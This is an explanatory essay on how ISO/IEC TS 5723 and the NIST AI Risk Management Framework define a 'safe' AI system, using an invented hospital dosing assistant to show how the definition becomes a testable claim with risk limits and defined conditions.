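# What "safe" means for an AI system in ISO/IEC TS 5723 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

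## The definition, its origin and its standing

*Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022) defines safety, in entry 3.2.17, as a "property of a system such that it does not ...". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published this vocabulary for trustworthy technology in 2022. Six months later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the definition, nearly unchanged, to open a short section headed "Safe" in its AI Risk Management Framework.

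ISO/IEC TS 5723 is a nine-page vocabulary with a scope, a list of terms and an index. It sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail, and neither it nor the NIST framework is a law or a test procedure. It covers information technology in general, and its introduction mentions AI as one of several developments that have made systems more complex. It lists fifteen characteristics as examples of trustworthiness, which include safety, accuracy, privacy and security. ISO and IEC took the definitions of these characteristics from their existing vocabularies and, where a word had several definitions, chose the one that best suited the context.

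The NIST document is the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, or AI RMF, of 26 January 2023. Congress directed NIST to develop it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the framework is voluntary, belongs to no particular sector or use, and should suit organisations of any size. Part 1 is about how to think about AI risk. It includes NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system and contains the sentence on safety. Part 2, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the practical work into four functions:

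- Govern concerns the organisation itself: its policies, its division of responsibility and its attitude to risk. It runs through all the other work.
- Under Map, a team writes down the purpose, users and setting of a system and identifies the risks that arise there. By the end it should know enough for a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system at all.
- Measure is the testing and monitoring of those risks, before deployment and regularly during operation.
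- Under Manage, the organisation uses the measurements to keep watch on the risks and respond to them.

The definition of safety is most relevant to Map, where a team would write down the conditions, and to Measure, where it would collect the evidence. NIST does not require a fixed order and warns that the actions under the four functions are not a checklist.

### Hazard, danger state and risk

Under the definition, a safe system avoids a state in which something is in danger, or a *danger state* for short. A danger state can pass without anyone getting hurt, and the definition contains neither the word "harm" nor any probability. Safety engineers distinguish a danger state from a *hazard*, which is a potential source of harm, and from *risk*, which combines the likelihood of a harmful event with how bad its consequences would be.

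An invented example shows how a hazard, a danger state and harm differ. A hospital uses a *dosing assistant*, an AI system that proposes 2,000 medication doses a day for adult inpatients, and a pharmacist checks each proposal. The records list some patients' weights in pounds, but the software reads them as kilograms. That mismatch is a hazard even on days when no such patient comes in. One morning the assistant proposes more than twice the right dose, the pharmacist overlooks the error, and the order goes to the ward. The patient's health is now in danger, so the system has led to a danger state. If a nurse then notices the error and withholds the dose, the patient is not harmed, but the danger state still occurred.

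Suppose that one proposal in 100,000 ends in a danger state of this sort. At 2,000 proposals a day, the hospital would see one about every 50 days. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on how severe the injuries could be and how much risk the hospital is ready to bear. The definition of "safe" in entry 3.2.17, however, uses the words "does not" and sets no threshold, so on a literal reading a single such case within the defined conditions means that the assistant is not safe.

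NIST seems to read the definition less literally. One outcome under Measure makes sense only if some risk can remain in a safe system: the organisation has shown the system to be safe, the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, and the system can fail safely.

### From expectation to property to norm

The sentence is much older than its use for AI. The earliest version in this line is in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1998), standard 15026, which covers the demands that a larger system places on the software inside it. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a 2017 standard on software life cycles, has the same opening words. The sentence in TS 5723 comes from the 2017 standard, and NIST took it from TS 5723, first for the public comment draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and then for the final text.

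| Date | Document | How the sentence begins | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | ISO/IEC 15026 | "expectation that a system" | a belief about a system |
| 2017 | ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 | "expectation that a system" | a belief about a system |
| July 2022 | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | "property of a system such that it" | a fact about a system |
| August 2022 | NIST, second draft of the AI RMF | AI systems "should not" | a norm for systems |
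| January 2023 | NIST, AI RMF 1.0 | AI systems should "not" | a norm for systems |

"Expectation" was a natural word in the 1998 standard, ISO/IEC 15026, because there were specific people to hold the expectation and a procedure that gave them grounds for it. The standard described how to assign "integrity levels" to software. For a component whose failure could be dangerous, the level was a limit on how often it might fail, set so that the risks of the whole system stayed tolerable. The design authority, which was responsible for producing the design, and an independent authority, which certified the result, had to negotiate and agree on which kinds of risk mattered and which levels to use.

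The same standard had terms for the steps that lead to danger. A "threat" was a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to an adverse effect, which is close to what a danger state is here. An "initiating event" could lead to a threat, and a "mitigating function", if it worked, prevented this. In the hospital, the wrong proposal is the initiating event, the pharmacist's check is the mitigating function, and the order waiting on the ward is the threat. A "system" could include people and facilities as well as software, so the pharmacist might count as part of the system whose safety is being judged. ISO/IEC withdrew the standard in 2011. TS 5723 includes its sentence on safety but not its integrity levels or certifying authority.

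The 1998 wording does not say whose expectation counts, but suppose it is the hospital medication committee's. If the committee expects, on good grounds, that the assistant will not endanger patients, then the assistant is safe in the 1998 sense. A later overdose would show that the expectation was mistaken, but not that the committee never held it. Two committees with different evidence could also hold different expectations of the same software without either misusing the word "safe".

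The 2022 wording makes safety a property of the system, so the assistant either has it or lacks it, whatever anyone believes. The assistant could be unsafe for years without anyone knowing, and a committee that had called it safe would have been wrong the whole time. This makes the claim of safety stronger but also harder to support. The assistant makes 2,000 proposals a day, or 730,000 a year, and "does not" applies to every one that falls within the defined conditions, including those that nobody examined closely. Because those conditions are part of the definition, the same software can be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another that records weights differently.

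ISO/IEC recorded the change from "expectation" to "property" in the source note under the entry, but gave no reason. It may have been made only for consistency, since other characteristics in the list are defined as a "property", an "ability" or a "measure". The definition of trustworthiness in TS 5723 suggests a better reason. It is the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", and a note adds that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. If safety were itself an expectation, a trustworthy system would have to meet an expectation about an expectation, and it is hard to see what anyone would verify. Under the new wording, stakeholders expect the system to have a property, and they can check whether it does. The entry now works this way, whether or not that was the reason for the change.

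The safety entry has no note explaining "defined conditions", and it leaves open who defines them and in how much detail. The definition of reliability a page earlier uses a similar phrase, "under given conditions", but there ISO/IEC added a note that the conditions include mode of operation, stress levels, environmental conditions and maintenance.

NIST's "should" is a different kind of change because it turns the vocabulary entry's definition of a safe system into a statement of what AI systems ought to be like. Such a norm can hold even if no system satisfies it, and an organisation can endorse it in good faith while its own product falls short. "We use the AI RMF" is therefore not by itself evidence for "our system is safe", though it is easy to treat it as such in a sales document.

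The norm also needs someone to carry it out, since software cannot take on a duty. After the definition, NIST lists what people can do to make operation safer: follow responsible practices in design, development and deployment; give deployers clear information; make responsible decisions as deployers and end users; and document risks using evidence from actual incidents. For the dosing assistant, this work falls to the vendor, the hospital and the pharmacist, and NIST leaves them to decide how to divide it.

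SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2024), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, still used the old wording in May 2024. It defined safety as an expectation and cited the 1998 standard, which had been withdrawn more than twelve years earlier. Two engineers can therefore both quote "the ISO definition" and disagree about whether safety is a belief or a fact. Anyone who claims safety in these terms should cite the document's number and year.

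### The words that NIST dropped

The second draft of the AI RMF, released on 18 August 2022, a month after TS 5723, had a longer sentence on safety. Before the part about danger, it included a clause that AI systems should not "cause physical or psychological harm". NIST put everything from "should not" onwards in quotation marks and named TS 5723 as the source, but the published entry does not contain the words about physical or psychological harm. The longer version also appeared in a law firm's summary of the draft, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*.

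The source of the extra words is unclear. NIST may have worked from a pre-publication version of the vocabulary, but that is a guess. The words were gone by January 2023. NIST also moved the opening quotation mark. The draft had included "should" in the quotation, but it now falls outside as NIST's own word.

Under the draft, a system could be unsafe either by causing harm or by leading to danger. The harm criterion makes little difference for physical harm, since a patient injured by a wrong dose was in danger before the injury. It matters more for psychological harm, which the final text covers only if "health" includes mental health. If a quotation of the AI RMF's definition of safety names psychological harm, it comes from the draft.

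NIST also revised the rest of the section. In the August draft, it wrote that safe operation "requires" responsible practices, but in the final January version it made the weaker claim that these practices improve safe operation. Other changes made the text more demanding. NIST added a passage on severity to the safety section, calling for the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk management where there is a risk of serious injury or death. It also added human intervention to the draft's list, which already included the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function. This addition matters for the dosing assistant because, on most days, a pharmacist who can overrule a single proposal is more useful than a switch that turns off the whole system.

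### Standing and revision

Companies are not required to use the definition, but it has spread because other bodies have adopted it. The clearest case is *MITIGATING AI RISK*, the guidelines that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued in 2024 for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. *MITIGATING AI RISK* credits the definition to NIST, although its wording, which includes "property of a system", comes from TS 5723 rather than the AI RMF. It adds that safety involves reducing "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms".

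In that addition, "reducing" makes safety a matter of degree, whereas under the definition a system either leads to danger or does not. The mention of unexpected harms is a larger change. A hospital can estimate how often its dosing assistant will propose an overdose, because it knows to look for overdoses, but it may not have foreseen that, after a year of good proposals, pharmacists would start to approve them without reading. Nobody can estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has thought of, which may be why DHS wrote "possibility" for unexpected harms and "probability" for expected ones. DHS also tells operators to consider their own circumstances, because the risks depend heavily on the setting.

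Some US states have attached legal consequences to the framework. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement to the AI RMF or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act included a similar defence that named the AI RMF. Lawmakers later postponed the start of the act to June 2026, and a company should check the current statute before relying on the defence. Virginia's legislature passed a bill that gave credit for following the framework, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025.

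These provisions give a company legal credit for following a risk management process, whether or not its system later endangers someone. A company that hasn't followed one can be denied the credit even if its system is safe. None of the provisions requires a court to decide whether a system has the property defined in entry 3.2.17.

NIST is revising the AI RMF, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. The section on safety mentions none of these topics, so the instruction gives no reason to expect a new definition, though a revision can go beyond its instructions. No draft seems to have appeared by November 2026, and version 1.0 remains the one to cite. Under NIST's 2022 numbering scheme, a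 major revision would become version 2.0 and a minor one 1.1.

In the meantime, NIST has built on the framework with "profiles", which apply it to one technology or sector. It published the profile on generative AI in July 2024, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, which the DHS guidelines also cover. Slides for a 2026 keynote by Schlenoff of NIST mention plans for further guidance to federal agencies on using the AI RMF. An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. NIST's retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still uses the name AI RMF.

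ISO's rules call for a review of a technical specification within three years of publication, after which members can confirm, revise or withdraw it. TS 5723 was published in July 2022, so its first review was due in 2025. A new edition would not automatically change the AI RMF, because NIST cites the 2022 edition by year.

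## Turning the definition into a claim that can be tested

A hospital that wants to test whether its dosing assistant is safe first has to know what would count against the claim. The wording of entry 3.2.17 is precise enough to settle that, once its parts have names:

*System S is safe for conditions C if no run of S under any condition in C reaches a state in D.*

With Reach(S, c) for the set of all states that S can get into when it runs under condition c, the same claim in symbols is:

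Safe(S, C) ⇔ Reach(S, c) ∩ D = ∅ for every c in C

The right-hand side means that the states the system can reach and the danger states have no member in common. The letters stand for the following:

- S is the system, and whoever makes the claim has to draw its boundary. For the dosing assistant, S could be the software alone or the software together with the pharmacist who checks it.
- C is the set of defined conditions. Each member c is one complete situation, with a particular patient, record, user and ward.
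- D is the set of danger states. A patient with sepsis is in danger before the assistant reads anything, so D should contain only states in which the danger comes from the system. The words "lead to" in the definition do this work.

A run is one complete use of the system. Here, it starts when the assistant reads a patient's record and ends when a nurse gives or withholds the dose. AI software can give different answers to the same input, so one condition can have many runs, and the claim covers them all.

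One run that ends in a dangerous state refutes the claim. Confirming it is much harder, because nobody can watch every run.

### What follows from the form

If the vendor removes some conditions from C, a system that was safe under the longer list is still safe, because every run possible under the shorter list was already possible under the longer one. A system that failed under the longer list may now pass. Suppose the only fault is that the software confuses pounds and kilograms. The vendor could make the claim true by fixing the software or by writing "weights in kilograms only" into the conditions. But the second step protects patients only if the hospital really keeps those whose weights are recorded in pounds away from the assistant.

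If C contains nothing, there is no run to check, and the claim is vacuously true of every system, even an assistant that proposes random numbers. No vendor would publish an empty C, but C can be empty in practice, for example if it requires complete and error-free records and the hospital has none. A subtler problem is a condition that guarantees the conclusion by itself. If C includes "the pharmacist detects every wrong dose", no wrong dose can reach the ward, whatever the software does.

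A reader can guard against this by checking how much of the real work falls within C. If the conditions cover 1,400 of the 2,000 proposals a day, the hospital's claim applies to 70 per cent of them. Neither the claim nor the definition establishes whether the other 600 are safe or dangerous. Those patients still get their doses, so their risk needs a separate analysis.

For other products, ISO and IEC limit how narrowly a supplier can define the conditions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, tells people who draft standards to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Such misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A pharmacist who approves proposals without reading them would be an example. Entry 3.2.17 has no such requirement, so a vendor who lists only ideal pharmacists in C does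 not violate it.

Two systems that are each safe alone may also be dangerous together. Suppose the hospital and the vendor both notice the trouble with pounds. The hospital changes its records system to convert every weight to kilograms, but leaves the label "pounds" on the record. In the same week, the vendor changes the assistant to convert any weight with that label. Either change alone would solve the problem, but together they convert the weight twice, so the assistant treats a patient who weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms) as weighing 36 kilograms, and the patient gets less than half the correct dose. Each system was safe under conditions that did not include the change to the other.

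Under Guide 51, a repair like this one should not reduce one risk by creating another that is intolerable. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, goes further and requires any safety strategy to consider all the safety-related systems in combination. For the hospital, this means the assistant's conditions should include the behaviour of the records system, and a change to either system requires reassessing the claim about the other.

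### Why almost nothing is strictly safe

The logical form, like the wording it comes from, contains no probability or level of acceptable risk, so a danger state that occurs in one run out of ten counts the same as one that occurs in one out of ten billion.

Suppose each proposal has the same small chance p of ending in a danger state, independently of the others. The chance of a whole year without a danger state is then (1 − p)^730,000. If p is one in 100,000, as in the earlier example, that chance is less than one in a thousand. For it to be 99 per cent, p would have to be about one in 73 million. Even then, the assistant would not be safe in the strict sense, because a danger state would still be possible.

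The same goes for cars, staircases and aspirin. According to ISO/IEC, all products and systems include hazards and therefore carry some remaining risk. An assistant that never proposed a dose would pass the strict test if the test ignored harm to patients waiting for their medicine.

Engineers who work with IEC 61508 can't claim that a safety-related system is perfect, because the standard limits how low a failure rate they may set as a target for any single system. The lowest target allowed is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands for a system that rarely has to act, and one in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) for a system in frequent or continuous use. According to IEC, these are the lowest rates currently achievable for fairly complex systems, though simple ones may do better.

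### Definitions that set a level of risk

Other standards define "safety" by the level of risk. In Guide 51, safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and a tolerable risk is one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". ISO and IEC wrote Guide 51 for their own drafters, and it covers technical specifications as well as full standards. The two bodies have published both definitions, eight years apart. In the guide, they also say it is a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from all hazards. They prefer drafters to avoid the word where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

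IEC 61508 belongs to the same family. Its draft third edition makes Guide 51 a normative reference, so parts of the guide count as requirements. The revision's scope text, posted by BSI, the British standards body, includes the phrase "the achievement of a tolerable risk". Electropedia, IEC's general dictionary, has a matching entry for *safety* that begins "freedom from unacceptable risk". The second edition of IEC 61508 is still in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third.

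Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 that defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The current vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), is due for revision and is narrower than entry 3.2.17 of TS 5723, because it covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics. The TS 5723 definition also applies when an AI system works exactly as its developers built it and still proposes a dangerous dose.

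The US military standard MIL-STD-882E defines safety in absolute terms, as TS 5723 does, although people often group it with these other standards. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness" or damage to equipment, property or the environment, without TS 5723's qualification about defined conditions. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety* lists revision E with its Change 1 as the current version. NIST's *safety*, in the agency's computer security glossary, gives both the military wording and the older "expectation" wording from the 2017 standard, and does not indicate which to use.

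| Document | Wording | Where the level of risk comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | "does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state" of danger | no level |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | the current values of society |
| Electropedia | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | a balance of several factors, including human behaviour |
| ISO 26262 | "absence of unreasonable risk" | societal moral concepts |
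| MIL-STD-882E | "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury" and other losses | no level in the definition; a named authority accepts the risk |

The last row shows how an absolute definition can work in practice. Under MIL-STD-882E, a team gives each hazard a severity, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and a probability, from Improbable to Frequent. A matrix turns each pair into a risk level of Low, Medium, Serious or High. Before anyone is exposed to the hazard, an authority the department has designated must accept the risk. For Serious and High risks, a user representative must also formally agree.

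An overdose can kill, so the dosing assistant's hazard would be Catastrophic. A pharmacist's check might reduce its probability to Improbable, which the Department of Defense generally takes to mean less than one in a million. The matrix would still rate the risk Medium, the lowest rating for a Catastrophic hazard that still exists. A further probability level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard has been removed, and no amount of training or warning is enough to reach it. Eliminated is the only level that meets the same standard's definition of safety, and every other level involves a recorded decision to accept the remaining risk.

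The case for a built-in level is mostly practical. Nothing is safe in the strict sense, so the word can't help a hospital choose between the assistant and the doctors who wrote the prescriptions before. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the AI RMF, makes the related argument that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because an organisation with unrealistic expectations may waste effort that should go to more serious risks. *Summary and Conclusions*, a chapter in a book on automotive system safety, adds that "unreasonable risk" covers every cause of danger, whether or not a component has failed. The strict definition does too, so this point favours the risk-based wording only over definitions limited to malfunctions.

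A level of tolerable risk can also be too generous. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, argues that absence of unreasonable risk only means that a car is not dangerous enough for a recall. Koopman compares this to settling for food that is "not poisonous" when people want food that is edible. Koopman instead proposes a set of safety constraints that come from stakeholders and can limit more than the overall risk. For example, a hospital might insist that no order ever exceed the maximum dose on the drug's label, even if occasional violations would hardly change the total number of injuries.

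The tolerable level of risk can also change. Guide 51 calls for reviewing it when new technology makes improvements affordable, so a machine could cease to be safe without changing at all. That is reasonable as policy, but awkward if safety is supposed to be a property of the system. With an absolute definition, two people who disagree about how much risk is tolerable can still agree on whether a danger state has occurred. The military approach seems better. It uses the absolute definition to decide what counts as a failure, and a separate, signed limit on how many failures are acceptable.

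### Who sets the level

NIST's framework has the same two parts, but no designated authority. It uses the strict definition from TS 5723 and adds *risk tolerance*, an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST does not prescribe a tolerance. It says organisations should follow their sector's laws and guidelines where these exist, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where they don't.

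The one outer limit is that if the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage it. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not be ready for use where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance.

A draft European standard takes a similar approach. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) is meant to support the EU's AI Act. The two European standards bodies released it for comment in May 2026, and the text may change before its planned publication in March 2027. It takes its definition of acceptable risk from Guide 51 and requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it does not specify any acceptable levels. Providers must judge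 the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk, covering foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.

If the EU lists the final standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A company's own criteria would then have some legal weight, which they don't have under the AI RMF alone.

One objection is that developers set the limits their own systems must meet. A vendor that measures one danger state in 100,000 proposals can then declare a tolerance of one in 50,000 and pass. Objective criteria help an outsider check whether the vendor met its limit, but not whether the limit was strict enough. NIST acknowledges that using the AI RMF alone will not give an organisation the right incentives.

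The usual reply is that acceptable risk differs by use. The same language model might draft the canteen menu in one department and propose doses in another, and no single risk limit would suit both. NIST calls risk tolerance highly contextual for this reason. IEC's vocabulary for electrical energy storage similarly leaves intolerable risk to be defined case by case, in a note to its definition of safety.

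This is a good reason to have many limits, but not to let the seller choose them. In the military procedure, the limit also depends on the case, but the contractor who builds the system does not accept the risk on behalf of the people exposed to it. A hospital can apply the same principle without waiting for a regulator. Its medication committee, ideally including a patient, can set the limit before it sees the vendor's test results. The AI RMF does not prevent this, and CEN-CENELEC say that consulting affected people is useful for setting the criteria.

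### A limit for the dosing assistant

With a limit t, the claim becomes:

P(D | C) ≤ t

P(D | C) is the probability that a run under conditions in C reaches a danger state. Engineers have long used claims of this form. IEC 61508 defines "safety integrity" as the probability that a system performs its safety functions "under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time" (2010 edition, quoted in *Integrity*, a book chapter on definitions of that word). Such a claim needs a period or some other unit, because one danger state per million proposals is a very different rate from one per million years.

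Suppose that the committee settles on one in a million per proposal. Written out, the claim is:

*For an adult inpatient whose weight is on record in kilograms, and with a pharmacist's check, the probability that a proposal leads to an order that endangers the patient is at most 1 in 1,000,000.*

An assistant exactly at this limit would cause a danger state about once every 500 days, so the hospital would have slightly more than a 50% chance of seeing at least one in a given year. The committee has to be willing to state this risk publicly. The assistant from the earlier example, with one danger state in 100,000 proposals, has a rate ten times the limit. If t = 0, the claim is in practice the same as the strict one.

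The committee needs a reason for the limit it chooses. A sensible starting point is the rate of dangerous orders before the hospital bought the assistant. If one in 200,000 of the doctors' own prescriptions led to a dangerous order, the new limit would be five times stricter. NIST warns that such human baselines are hard to establish, because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The committee may also want a lower limit for errors that can kill than for errors that cause a rash.

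In the probabilistic form, an empty C no longer makes a system "safe". If no run ever takes place under C, P(D | C) is undefined, because computing it would mean dividing by zero, so there is no claim to test. But narrowing C does not always make the claim easier to meet, and widening it can help a vendor. If half of all proposals were repeat orders for vitamins, which carry almost no danger, adding them to C would roughly halve P(D | C) without protecting anyone.

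An average can also hide changes in how a system fails. *Integrity* objects to treating a system property as a probability because someone could change the code so that it fails differently while the probability stays the same. This is a practical worry for the hospital. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 daily proposals are for dialysis patients, and an update moves all of the assistant's dangerous errors into that group. The overall rate could still be one in a million, but the rate for dialysis patients would be one in 10,000.

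The remedy is to apply the limit to each group of patients separately, so that P(D | g) ≤ t for every group g in C. Including the vitamins then no longer helps, because every other group has to meet the limit without them. If the assistant can't meet the limit for dialysis patients, the committee can accept a higher limit for that group and take responsibility for it, or take those patients out of C and have a doctor work out their doses.

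## Writing down the defined conditions

A limit of one danger state in a million proposals means little without the conditions C. So far, C for the dosing assistant requires only an adult inpatient, a weight in kilograms and a pharmacist's check. It does not specify which drugs the assistant may handle, how old the laboratory results may be or whether the vendor may replace the software overnight. Any of these could change how often patients end up in danger.

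Neither TS 5723 nor the AI RMF specifies who writes the conditions or how. NIST (2023) comes closest, stating that everyone involved with an AI system shares responsibility for deciding whether it suits a given purpose. Work that everyone is responsible for often goes undone, so it is better to divide it. The vendor can write a first draft, because it knows what it built and tested. The hospital can correct the draft, because it knows its wards, and its medication committee can sign the final list and the risk limit.

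### What goes on the list

The Map function covers most of what a team has to write down, but the items are scattered over many separate outcomes and over NIST's *Map*, a chapter of suggested actions in the framework's online Playbook. An order that suits a safety claim is:

1. The purpose, as one specific task. "Proposes doses of drugs that a doctor has already chosen" is better than "supports prescribing", because it rules out choosing the drug. NIST notes that a clear and narrow task makes risks easier to map.
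2. The users, and the training they need.
3. The people affected, who are often not the users. Pharmacists use the assistant, but patients take the drugs.
4. The inputs: which data the system needs, in what units and how recent. NIST also wants teams to document the limits of the system's knowledge.
5. The surroundings, such as the country, the type of ward and the time of day.
6. The software version.
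7. The connected tools, including data sources, networks and other AI systems. For the assistant, the most important one is the records system, since a change there could make it convert a weight twice.
8. The human checks: who checks what, at which point, and with what power to intervene.
9. The period for which the claim holds.

A version number and an end date also belong on the list. None of the outcomes under Map includes either, though NIST does advise teams to keep verifying their assumptions about where people use the system. The version number matters because a new model is a different system S, and evidence about the old one may not apply to it. An end date makes someone check the conditions again even if nobody has noticed a change, such as a ward gradually admitting sicker patients.

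Not every update needs to end the claim. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A vendor could similarly list in advance the updates that the claim allows, such as a new screen layout, and agree that any other change ends it.

Human checks usually need to be described in more detail. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that vagueness about a person's role hides risks, and lists roles that range from correcting errors to being a "warm body". The hospital's claim depends on the pharmacist correcting errors. Checking 2,000 proposals a day at one minute each takes more than 33 hours, or over four full shifts. If two pharmacists share the work, each proposal gets less than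 half a minute.

NIST also suggests documenting the settings outside the intended use and deciding which purposes count as "off-label". The most useful exclusions to document are the ones closest to normal use, such as a 17-year-old on an adult ward, because staff are most likely to use the assistant in those cases anyway.

### The operational design domain

Automated driving has the most developed method for stating conditions. Carmakers describe an *operational design domain*, the circumstances in which they designed a system to drive. The term comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the domain can restrict the environment, geography and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent.

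ISO 34503 adds a taxonomy, which helps two companies describe the same road in the same terms. *Operational Design Domain*, an online guide, gives sample entries:

- Geography: a country, a city or an approved road network
- Road structure: a motorway, an urban street or a parking facility
- Speed: the vehicle's own speed and that of the surrounding traffic
- Environment: rain or snow

For example, the version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot that German regulators approved in December 2021 could take over the driving only on suitable stretches of motorway in Germany, in heavy traffic and at no more than 60 km/h. The car can check each of these conditions itself and hand control back to the driver when one no longer holds.

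Similarly, the dosing assistant can look up the patient's age, the unit of weight and the date of the last kidney test before each proposal, and decline to make one if anything is missing. This is more reliable than a sentence in the manual, which a tired doctor might forget.

A domain sets boundaries rather than listing cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, so testers have to choose scenarios that cover the essential ones. They need the boundaries before they can choose. In *Setting AI in context*, a case study of automated driving, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) point out that developers must know the operating context before they can guarantee anything about performance or safety. According to the University of York's guidance, developers may have to restrict the domain further if the evidence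 within it is too weak.

Conditions are harder to define for a system that reads free text. A road can be described by its number of lanes and speed limit, but a doctor can write almost anything in a patient's notes. The simplest solution for the dosing assistant is to let it read only fixed fields, such as age, weight and kidney function. It then misses anything recorded only in the notes, including warnings that don't fit any field, so the pharmacist has to read the notes.

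### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

People don't always use a system as its developer intended, and whoever writes the list has to decide whether the claim still covers them when they don't. The EU's lawmakers used two terms for this in the AI Act:

- The *intended purpose* is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", together with the context and conditions that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.
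- *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose" but that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

Guide 51 mentions only human behaviour, but the AI Act also refers to other systems, which would matter if the hospital let an AI agent request doses from the assistant.

A developer can also try to exclude misuse from its safety claim by forbidding it in the terms of use. For example, the vendor of the dosing assistant might require pharmacists to read every proposal, and then say that the claim doesn't cover any dose a pharmacist approved without reading.

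There are good reasons to allow this. The vendor can't supervise the hospital's staff, but the hospital chooses and trains them. A claim that covered everything a user might do would be false of every useful system. No dosing software, for example, can protect a patient from a nurse who enters a false weight on purpose. A hospital that follows the rules also wants to know its own risk, and an average that includes careless hospitals would overstate it.

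However, the patients never agreed to the terms, and a ban alone does not change the dose anyone receives. NIST tells organisations to expect people to repurpose and misuse widely deployed tools regardless of anyone's intentions. In comments on the framework's second draft, UC Berkeley recommended that teams identify "misuse/abuse cases" as part of Map. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that once developers know how a system malfunctions in use, they can foresee the harm and should not rely on lay users to notice the problem.

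The choice can determine whether a system passes. Suppose the assistant proposes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 times, and a pharmacist who reads the proposals misses one such error in 200. If pharmacists read everything, one proposal in two million leads to a dangerous order, which is within the committee's limit of one in a million. Now suppose that they approve one proposal in 100 without reading it, whether or not the dose is right. The rate becomes:

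1/10,000 × (0.99 × 1/200 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 1/670,000

The same software now fails. To meet the limit, the hospital would have to reduce unread approvals to about one in 200.

The safety claim should cover approvals given without reading, because they are so predictable. It can exclude deliberate sabotage if the vendor says so openly and the hospital handles it another way.

The vendor can also block a misuse in the software instead of forbidding it. If the assistant does not propose a dose for anyone under 18, the claim can cover cases where a doctor tries to use it for a child.

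European regulators seem to be taking a similar approach. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, a provider cannot avoid the stricter rules for high-risk systems just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. A provider that presents its system as broadly applicable must exclude those uses clearly and in all its materials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may be a demanding standard.

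Under the draft, human involvement would also have no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. The vendor therefore could not use the pharmacist to avoid the high-risk rules, though the hospital can still rely on the pharmacist in its safety claim. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and the high-risk rules now apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

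### General-purpose models

The procedure depends on somebody knowing what the system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, supplies it to companies that build it into many different products. The developer does not know all of these uses, so it cannot write one C that fits them all.

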